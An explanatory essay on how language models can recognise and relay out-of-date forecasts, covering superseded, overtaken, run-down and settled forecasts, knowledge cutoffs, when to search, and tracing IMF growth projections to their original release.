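# How language models should pass on other people's forecasts that may be out of date

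## What a secondhand forecast is and how it goes out of date

A secondhand forecast is a prediction that a language model repeats but did not make. People ask chatbots when interest rates will fall, who will win an election or whether a storm will reach the coast. The model usually repeats an earlier forecast from an economist, a pollster, a betting market or a weather service. That is often sensible, since those forecasters knew the subject well. But since then, the forecaster may have revised the forecast, events may have made it implausible, or the outcome may have become known. A forecast is stale when a model should no longer give it as current.

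### One question, answered twice

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a user asks when AI will outperform most professionals. A poor answer is "Experts say 2050." The year is real. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). A better answer draws on the same survey:

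The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel will agree that commercially available AI outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The survey is almost seven months old, and some forecasters now expect much faster progress. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

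The short answer, "experts say 2050," omits a condition that changes the number. 2050 is the median date only if the milestone arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of seeing it by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% somewhere around 2057. This arithmetic is rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the other. Still, the short answer makes the panel sound more confident of an early date than it was. It also leaves out the wide spread of the conditional forecast, whose middle half runs from 2039 to 2065.

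The milestone is missing too. The user asked about "most professionals", but the panel considered a much harder milestone, AI that beats the 90th-percentile worker, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. AI could outperform most professionals in most fields years before it met that test. A footnote to the institute's own post describes the milestone differently, as AI that outdoes top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A model that used the footnote would pass on the forecast with different wording from the question the panel answered.

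Strictly speaking, the panelists were predicting a future vote of their own panel. Similar wording has already caused trouble. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that an earlier question asked the same panel what share of panelists would agree with a statement, and that the first write-up presented the answers as plain probabilities. The organizers corrected the wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

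Finally, "experts say 2050" leaves out when the experts said it. Four dates matter, and the example includes all of them.

| Date | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Information date | The latest evidence the forecaster used | 11 May 2026, the last day of polling |
| Issue date | When the forecaster published | 2 June 2026 |
| Target date | The date or period the forecast is about | Any time before 2100, with 2050 as the conditional median |
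| Relay date | When the model repeats the forecast | 5 December 2026 |

The information date and the issue date are only three weeks apart here, so confusing them would do little harm. In other cases the gap is much larger. The research project AI Impacts polled AI researchers in late 2024, and its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. A model that judged those answers by their publication date would treat them as much more recent evidence than they are.

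### Four ways to go stale

A forecast is *superseded* when the same forecaster has issued a newer version. Suppose that on Monday the weather service gives Saturday a 70% chance of rain, and on Thursday it lowers the figure to 20%. Anyone who repeats the 70% figure on Friday is passing on a forecast the weather service has replaced.

AI forecasts can change almost as abruptly. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By this they meant AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected that milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate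 slowdown. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a report in which METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate.

A forecast is *overtaken* when events since the information date have changed the outlook, whether or not the forecaster has revised the forecast. For example, if a courier promises a parcel by three o'clock and the van breaks down at noon, the forecast is overtaken at noon, even if the tracking page still shows three o'clock all afternoon.

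In the spring survey, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months of the forecast period remained, so the median forecast could be right only if progress nearly stopped. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the survey on 2 June, the forecast already needed a caveat, which the institute included in its post.

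A forecast has *run down* when part of its period has passed without the event, so that the old probability no longer fits the time left. If a plumber says there is an 80% chance of arriving between eight and noon, and hasn't come by half past eleven, 80% is now too high, even though there has been no news and nobody has issued a new estimate. How far the figure should drop depends on when in the morning the plumber was most likely to come.

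Finally, a forecast is *settled* when the outcome is known. After a match ends, a forecast of a 60% chance of a home win is useful only for judging the forecaster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert on this same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Levent Alpöge found a proof of it with Anthropic's Claude, and volunteer mathematicians certified the proof in November 2026, as Linford (2026) recounts in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*. That settled the forecast about fourteen years before 2040, so a model that still offers the 60% as a view of the future is out of date.

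A forecast can go out of date because new information appears or because the forecasters replace it. METR's report made the August forecast by Lifland and colleagues out of date, and they then replaced that forecast in a November post. In the days between the report and the post, a model could have searched for a newer version of the forecast, found none and wrongly concluded that the August numbers were still current.

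Only seven months of the 2050 forecast's roughly 24 years have passed, too little to make it much less useful, and its outcome is not yet known. It is superseded only if the panel has answered the question again. The main concern is that events may have overtaken it. METR's report suggests this, and so does *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a record compiled in October. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. That is good reason to tell the user about newer evidence, but it doesn't show what the panel would say today, because AI can beat benchmarks earlier than forecast and still be some distance from mastering every non-physical occupation.

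### Four kinds of source

A forecast from a named expert is the judgment of one person, or a small group, in whatever form they chose. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a table of such predictions for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas. It gives 2026–2027 for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 2028–2030 for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, based on interviews and statements from 2025. Neither range has a probability attached, so a reader cannot tell whether it covers most of the years the expert thinks possible or only the most likely ones.

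The same table lists 2027 for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Todd notes that this was a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely course, and that its writers' median was later. Named experts also revise their forecasts irregularly. Lifland and colleagues intend to update regularly, but their August post was late because of other work, and the November one followed quickly because the evidence had surprised them.

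The headline figure from an expert survey is normally a median, which means half the respondents gave an earlier date or a lower number and half gave a later or higher one. Experts can disagree by almost any amount and still produce the same median. On the institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

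Large surveys are updated infrequently. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the project ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so the newest results were six years old before the 2022 edition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The superforecasters also gave 2047 in spring 2026, but they were different people forecasting a different milestone more than two years later. A model that has retained only "2047" cannot identify which forecast it came from.

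The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel more often, once a month. It also returns to the same people, which helps distinguish changes of mind from changes in who replied. But it doesn't update every forecast monthly. It first repeated a question after nine months, when it asked again how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies that the event is roughly 30% likely. Models often quote Metaculus alongside these markets, but it is a forecasting platform that combines probabilities submitted by participants. Prices and pooled forecasts can change at any hour while a question is open, so a figure in an article records the forecast at one moment. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026)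 is unusually careful about dates. It gives Metaculus probabilities from 11 August, forecasts by AI systems from various days in June and July, and a separate check on 19 August of which questions had closed. A model that labeled all of them "July 2026" would get most of the dates wrong.

There is decent evidence that such numbers are generally calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often the events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A bigger limitation is that many questions a user might ask have no market price to relay. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions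 and that the fine print on what counts as a "yes" often causes trouble.

Official agencies such as central banks, budget offices and weather services mostly publish on a known schedule, and their numbers often rest on a stated assumption. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget as if current laws will generally stay in place, so its deficit figure doesn't account for changes that Congress may well make. The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' economic projections four times a year, so a day-old projection is fine to use. The National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast for an active Atlantic storm every six hours, which makes a day-old forecast useless.

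### How a model comes to hold a forecast

The first of two ways a model can get a forecast is from its training data, the large body of text from which it learned. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts that text well, but does not store each claim with its date and source. The model may therefore reproduce "2047" without a dependable record of who said it or when. Its training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 cannot have learned of the spring survey from training, so what it presents as "the latest expert survey" will be at least one survey behind. Its knowledge of some subjects can end well before the cutoff its developer states.

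The other way is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or data when the user asks the question and gives them to the model to answer from. Retrieval can return material from after the cutoff, such as a post from last month or a market price from this morning. It can also return the August post by Lifland and colleagues when the November one exists, or a news story that repeats a survey and leaves out the polling dates. Even with a retrieved document, the model may still lack the information date.

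### Why a stale forecast is different from an outdated fact

If a model names a minister who resigned last month as the current one, the answer is false, and the user can check it on the government's website. By contrast, "The median expert said 2050" will still be a correct report in 2040 of what a panel answered in the spring of 2026, but it can mislead a user who wants to know what to expect when they ask.

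This makes stale forecasts harder to catch. A fact-checker who compares the answer with the original survey will find that they agree. Nobody can check the forecast against the outcome until the outcome is known, and even then a single result rarely proves a probability wrong. An expert who gave 60% to an event that then happened, for example, made no error. There may also be no newer figure to replace the old one, because events can make a forecast out of date before anyone revises it. Most experiments on how language models handle old information use facts, rules and recommendations, which have a current correct answer that researchers can score against. Their results apply only partly to forecasts. They can show whether a model notices dates and prefers newer documents, but a model could do both and still present the panel's forecast of 2050 as today's expectation.

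## Deciding whether to answer from memory or look the forecast up

When a user asks about the future, a model with a search tool can repeat a forecast from its training data or look for a newer one. A model shouldn't answer from memory just because a forecast was published before its knowledge cutoff, which is the date of the latest text in its training data. A model whose training data run to June 2026 may have learned little about the months before that date, and a forecast it remembers may since have been superseded.

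### What a stated cutoff leaves out

A spring 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the date the training text ends. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reliable date is January 2025, six months before the training data end. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two dates are the same, so no single margin between the dates suits every model.

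Training data tend to contain less about the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how well models know new Korean words, provides some evidence of this. Words that had been in use for a year or less at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents in the study's reference collection, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Across five models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose with the number of mentions. It also rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year of a word's age, even after adjusting for mentions. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' training data.

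A model's knowledge can become sparse well before its cutoff. *NeoQA* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes without search. Accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although the model's reported cutoff was December 2023. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline when they tested models on functions that had changed between versions of three widely used programming libraries. Scores fell steadily from the oldest releases to the newest. Nearness to the cutoff did not explain the decline, which suggests that a release can be poorly covered even if it came out long before the cutoff.

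These findings concern words, news and software, but they probably apply to forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute published its spring survey on 2 June 2026. A model whose training data ended that month could have learned from only a few weeks of writing about it, but years of writing about the 2023 survey that gave 2047.

A model's knowledge also fades at different dates in different subjects. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff of its Llama 3.3 70B model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand, and looked for dates when the average score dropped abruptly. For this model they found drops in February and September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on American financial data and found that its accuracy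 fell to chance after mid-2021. Some of the two-year difference may come from the methods, since one test used open questions and the other multiple choice. Even so, a model that can discuss the news of early 2023 may know little about that year's inflation figures, and it would be unwise to trust its memory of that year's inflation forecasts.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the news questions fell gradually, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and almost zero after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits only the second drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model in phases, with less material from the later period. But at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop in the last two weeks of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies ended a training phase then. Either the questions became harder at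 that point or the companies relied on much the same web text. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on a different set of questions fell a few weeks later, which slightly favors the shared-text explanation. Some stated cutoffs do match the scores well. xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024.

Training data can also contain more old text than new text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the publicly released training text of the model OLMo 2. The text ran to December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a smaller, more selective stage. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, measured how well models predict documents of different dates. According to Pęzik and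 colleagues' summary, it attributed the mismatch between its results and the models' stated cutoffs to old material in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates.

A model can learn a newer fact and still answer with the older one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. Decades of text with the old provinces would explain this, although the result doesn't prove it.

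This crowding out is plausible but unproven for forecasts, since none of these experiments counted old and new forecasts in training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on the betting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model trained on such pages could have learned many outdated probabilities for the same event.

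### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

If models could recognize the gaps in their knowledge, the stated cutoff would matter less. Qian and colleagues tested whether they can, using 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve rate decisions. They first asked for each value in an ordinary multiple-choice question, such as whether inflation in June 2023 was 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% or 2.8%. Then they asked the model to recall the value and listed each option twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that it was a guess.

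To measure knowledge, they excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. They estimated the end of each model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance.

| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing | Denied knowing facts from after its knowledge ended |
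|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 78% |

Qian and colleagues were concerned with tests of financial forecasting, in which a model gets undeserved credit if it denies knowing an outcome it has memorized. GPT-5, for instance, said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "guessed" it to the cent. For someone relaying forecasts, this error leads only to an unnecessary search. Claiming knowledge the model lacks does more harm. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its knowledge cutoff, and the rate stayed high for seven quarters past that date. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of all the facts but answered only 36–37% of the test questions correctly.

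GPT-5's perfect record in the last column is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real request because every question named a month, which the model could compare with its training cutoff. A user who asks "What do forecasters expect?" gives no date. A model could also correctly judge that it can recall the March projection but have no information that a June one exists.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, about two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured. The researchers told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer. After the last measured drop, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and averaged 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

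A further possibility is to search only when the model seems unsure. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found that this would miss many outdated answers. They asked six small open models 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned a company in a given year, and sorted the answers into five categories:

- *Stable-correct*: the fact has not changed since training, and the answer is right.
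- *Anachronism*: the fact has not changed since training, but the model names a holder from the wrong period.
- *Obsolete-current*: the fact has changed, and the model names the holder at the time of its cutoff. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024.
- *Stale-recall*: the fact has changed, and the model names some other past holder. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.
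- *Confabulation*: the fact has changed, and the model gives a name that never belonged on the list.

A model that answers from memory when asked for the forecast in the latest survey of AI researchers might give the one from the edition that was newest at its training cutoff, one from an edition years older, or a date that no survey ever produced.

Elbadry and colleagues found that models were less certain, on average, of stale-recall answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. If a system had searched only when the model's uncertainty passed the high threshold they chose, 55% of the stale-recall answers would not have triggered a search, and the models gave 31% of them with more confidence than the median correct answer. Cipollone and colleagues describe the same problem in programming, where a model looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge,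 and an old function that still runs gives no sign of one.

Elbadry and colleagues found a better signal inside the models by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to recognize facts that had changed since training. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier ranked the changed one higher 83–95% of the time, whereas methods based on uncertainty or correctness did little better than chance. But a model can't contain news from after its training, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the signal reflects competition between possible answers during recall. They also tested it only on positions and ownership, so their results don't establish whether it would detect a revised forecast.

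### What date the model works from

To judge a forecast's age, a model also needs today's date. van Adrichem and colleagues tested in two ways which year a model treats as the present. They asked it for the current year, and they gave it phrases such as "In 2021 there" to see whether it continued with a past form ("was") or a present or future one ("is" or "will"). In the second test, the model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones. In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff.

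Telling a model the date affected the year it stated much more than it affected its grammar. The researchers trained a small version of OLMo 2 to use a year given in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. They then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

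The second figure overstates the problem for everyday use, because most of those years are very far from the present and the test required an exact match. When the prompt gave 2017, the grammar implied 2020, only three years off. Other models did better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B always stated the given year, and its grammar matched in 53.3% of cases. In two of the twelve models compared, the grammar matched more often than the stated year did. The study didn't test forecasts, but it suggests that a model could correctly state that it is December 2026 and still write about a prediction for early 2026 as if the outcome were in the future.

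The position of the date in the prompt matters too. In a small follow-up test, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt of twelve models that were not using step-by-step reasoning. Ten still gave only the old Vietnamese province in 68–100% of their answers. When models reasoned first and the question began with an "as of" date, seven out of eight never gave the old province alone. So it seems sensible to put the date in the question and have the model work out the forecast's age before it answers, though none of these studies tested this with forecasts.

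The date a model receives is sometimes wrong. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4's built-in system prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024 and that the model would not reliably state later facts. Another participant reproduced the problem and noted that OpenAI's documentation gave 31 August 2025. A third wrote that the model could recall news up to June 2025 without searching. These are user reports, and the thread doesn't mention a fix. If they are right, the wrong date made the model treat more than a year of its own knowledge as missing.

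An experiment by Paleka and colleagues shows how such a line can have that effect. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Changing the prompt was enough to change the answer, though the date may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit.

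Published cutoffs can also conflict. The spring version of Anthropic's *Models overview* says Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January 2026, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. The August date matches the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, so the help page may be giving that instead of the training data cutoff. For newer models, *Models overview* directs readers to a separate page for both dates.

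### When to search and when to recall

Neither the stated cutoff nor the model's confidence is a reliable guide, so the model should decide mainly by the kind of forecast and what the user wants to know. It should first get today's date from the system clock and compare it with the forecast's target date. If the target date has passed, the user probably needs the outcome, and the model should look that up. If it hasn't, and the user wants to know what to expect now, the model should always look up four kinds of forecast.

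| Forecast | Example question | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | "What chance do traders give a rate cut this month?" | The latest price and the time of the quote |
| Weather | "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?" | The newest forecast and the hour of issue |
| Poll | "Who is ahead in the race for mayor?" | Recent polls and the days on which they were taken |
| Scheduled agency projection | "Where does the Federal Reserve expect interest rates to be at the end of 2027?" | The latest round and the date of the next one |

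The Federal Reserve question shows why a model with a recent cutoff may still need to look a forecast up. Suppose a user asks it on 5 December 2026, and the model has a stated cutoff of June 2026. The Federal Reserve publishes these projections in March, June, September and December. At best, the model's knowledge includes the June round but not September's. If its knowledge becomes unreliable six months before the cutoff, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it may stop at the December 2025 round, which is three rounds out of date. Either way, the model can't answer from memory. It should find the September projections, give their date and mention that a new round is due later in December.

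The same reasoning works for any forecaster with a regular schedule. If the time since the model's reliable knowledge ended is longer than the usual gap between forecasts, the model should assume a newer version exists. Expert forecasts and surveys come out less regularly, but a model with a search tool should normally look those up too when the user wants a current view. Lifland and colleagues changed their AI forecasts substantially in under three months, and a model couldn't have known in August that they would.

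A model has less need to search when the user asks what somebody predicted in the past. If the question is "When did AI researchers in 2016 expect human-level AI?", the model can answer from memory: "In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median date was 2061." Later surveys don't change what the 2016 respondents said. If the user asks when researchers expect human-level AI now, that figure is badly out of date and the model should search. Answering from memory is reasonable only if the model can give the forecaster, the milestone and the date of the forecast along with the number. If any of these is missing, or if the user is about to make an important decision, the model should check the source, because its memory of a survey can seem complete and still be wrong.

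Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer, because a search can return an old copy of a forecast. But it gives the model dated documents to compare, which it lacks when answering from memory. In programming tests by Cipollone and colleagues, giving models the relevant documentation raised their accuracy by 10–20 points, while telling them which version of the software to use made no measurable difference. By analogy, telling a model that it is December 2026 may help far less than giving it the December forecast.

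Without a search tool, the model has to decide whether an old forecast is still worth giving. For weather and market prices, it usually isn't. A rain forecast from last spring is no use for predicting this Saturday's weather, so the model should tell the user that it doesn't have access to the current forecast and refer them to the weather service. An old poll may be worth mentioning as background, with its dates, but not as evidence of who is ahead today.

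A forecast that is updated less often can still be a useful starting point. Suppose a user asks an offline model on 5 December 2026 what inflation will be in 2027. The model remembers that in December 2025 the central bank projected 2.4% for 2027, and that the bank publishes new projections every quarter. A good answer would be: "In December 2025 the central bank projected inflation of 2.4% for 2027. That was a year ago, and the bank has probably published several projections since. I can't look them up here, but the latest should be on the bank's website." If the model remembered the 2.4% but not who had projected it or when, it should leave the number out and tell the user where to look.

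## Finding the latest version and the original source

A search for a forecast usually returns several versions of it, mixed with news reports, summaries and copies. The model has to find the newest version from the forecaster the user asked about, then check it on the page where the forecaster published it. This takes five steps:

1. Name the forecaster, the series and the exact quantity before searching. "IMF, World Economic Outlook, world growth in 2026" will work better than "economic forecast".
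2. Search for the newest release in that series, with the current year and month in the query.
3. Check the release calendar to learn whether a newer release should exist and when the next one is due.
4. Follow any news report back to the forecaster's own page, and take the number and its conditions from there. For a market price, the original is the market's own page or data feed.
5. Record the information date, issue date, target date and relay date.

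### One forecast, four releases

Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 how fast the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow this year and next. The IMF publishes these forecasts in its *World Economic Outlook* series. The front matter of the October 2026 edition describes the series as appearing twice a year, in spring and fall. A model that relied on this description would miss the shorter Updates, which the IMF issued in January and July.

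The IMF's release dates for 2026 were 19 January, 14 April, 8 July and 13 October, roughly one every three months. On 5 December the October release is 53 days old, and if the IMF keeps to this pattern, the next one is due in January. A model that has found the October release can therefore stop searching, because it has no reason to expect a newer one.

The IMF's two latest forecasts differ only slightly. Its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected global growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. In October the IMF raised the 2026 figure to 3.1%, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. The 2027 figure stayed at 3.4%.

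When revisions are this small, a model can give the right number from an outdated release. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* gives growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027 as the IMF's "latest release". Those figures come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026). A model that used them in December would be right for 2026 but wrong for 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) also projected 3.1% for 2026, so a reader can't identify the release from that number alone.

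The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 together can identify the release, because no two releases in 2026 had the same pair. The January release, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), had 3.3% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027. Reports of a revision are another check. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that in July the IMF lowered its 2026 forecast by 0.1 points and raised its 2027 forecast by 0.2, which fits the April figures.

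The information date is harder to find. For the April edition, the IMF gives 1 April as the cutoff for its statistics, but it based its assumptions about the war in the Middle East on commodity futures prices from 10 March. The July release used commodity prices from 10 June, four weeks before it came out. For the October edition, the IMF held exchange rates at their average for 31 July to 28 August, and its executive directors discussed the report on 28 September. The model should therefore record late August or September as the information date, 13 October as the issue date, the calendar years 2026 and 2027 as the target dates, and 5 December as the relay date.

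### From a news report to the original

News reports are often the easiest pages to find, but their headlines can mislead even when the text is accurate. Kurtenbach (2026) covered the October release for the Associated Press in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, a headline that continues "but says economies will slow in 2027". In the text, which ABC News (2026) also published under the same title, the slowdown applies only to advanced economies, whose growth is forecast to fall from 2.1% to 1.9%.

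The IMF expects world growth to rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027. The Associated Press text omits the 2027 figure, but 耿 and 刘 (2026) include it in their report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*. A model that relied on the English headline would tell the user that growth was about to slow.

The dates on these pages are unreliable too. The Winnipeg Free Press and ABC News both date the report to the evening of 12 October, because it was still Monday in North America when the IMF released the forecast in Bangkok on Tuesday the 13th. Fortune published the same Associated Press report on 13 October under a different headline, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). A model could mistake these pages for three sources with two issue dates. All three carry the same agency's account of the forecast, so their agreement is not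 extra evidence that the figures are right.

Small details can show which release a news report is based on. 耿 and 刘 give an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel for 2026, which is the assumption used in the October release, while the July release used $89.27. If an article's details match an older release, the model should treat the article as a report of that release, whatever its date.

### Where searches go wrong

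Even if a search finds the right page, the model may not use it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. Their test suite, TREK, has 144 questions in areas such as sports, finance and politics, whose answers typically change over days or weeks. These are questions of fact, so the results apply to forecasts only by analogy.

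When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers first ruled out mistakes in the reference answer or the grading. They then checked whether the search had found the documents that contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If it hadn't, a second language model assessed the search queries. The researchers attributed the failure to the queries if they were poor, and to retrieval otherwise.

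In the second test, the researchers checked the model's reasoning by giving it only the right documents and asking the question again. If it still answered wrongly, they recorded a failure of interpretation. If it answered correctly, they restored the other search results, added any right documents that the search had missed, and asked once more. If the model then answered wrongly, they concluded that the other pages had distracted it. They ran this test even when the search had failed, so one wrong answer could count as a failure at more than one stage. Two human reviewers checked 94 errors and largely agreed with the automatic labels.

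The same method would work for a forecast. Suppose a model answers in December that the IMF expects growth of 3.0% in 2026, which is the July figure. If it searched for "IMF forecast July 2026", the query was at fault. If it searched for the latest forecast and got only July pages, retrieval failed. If the October report was among the results, the tester would give the model that report alone. If the model then answers 2.1%, which is the table's figure for advanced economies, it misread the evidence. If it answers 3.1%, the October figure, but returns to 3.0% when the July pages are added back, the July pages distracted it.

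Search helped every model that Hu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4, the best of the 13, rose from 48.6% without search to 70.1% with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%. Most of the remaining errors came after retrieval. Of the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and 100% of Gemini's involved a reasoning failure, while 27.8% and 23.1% involved a query or retrieval failure. The main cause was conflicting documents, which misled the models even when they had the evidence they needed.

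The choice of search tool still matters. With three other search tools, GPT-5.4 scored 36–43%, worse than with no search, so poor results can lead a model to get a question wrong that it could have answered from memory. Memory also helped more in this test than it would with a forecast issued after the model's cutoff, since at least 91 of the 144 questions asked about 2025 and GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is the end of August 2025.

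The reference answers also went out of date. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found in them, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written.

### Why the newest page can be wrong

"Take the newest page" seems a sensible rule, and it would have worked in earlier tests. Hu and colleagues examined two benchmarks in which nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could score well by always choosing the latest date. They therefore built a harder test with four kinds of misleading page:

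- *Outdated*: the page was right when it appeared, but the answer has changed.
- *Off the question*: the page is on the same topic, and often newer, but answers a slightly different question.
- *Republished*: the page repeats an old claim under a new date.
- *Fabricated*: the page copies the right document but changes a name or another detail.

The researchers kept the amount of misleading text roughly constant and changed the mix.

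| Documents the model received | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right documents only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Right documents and outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Right documents, outdated and off-question pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
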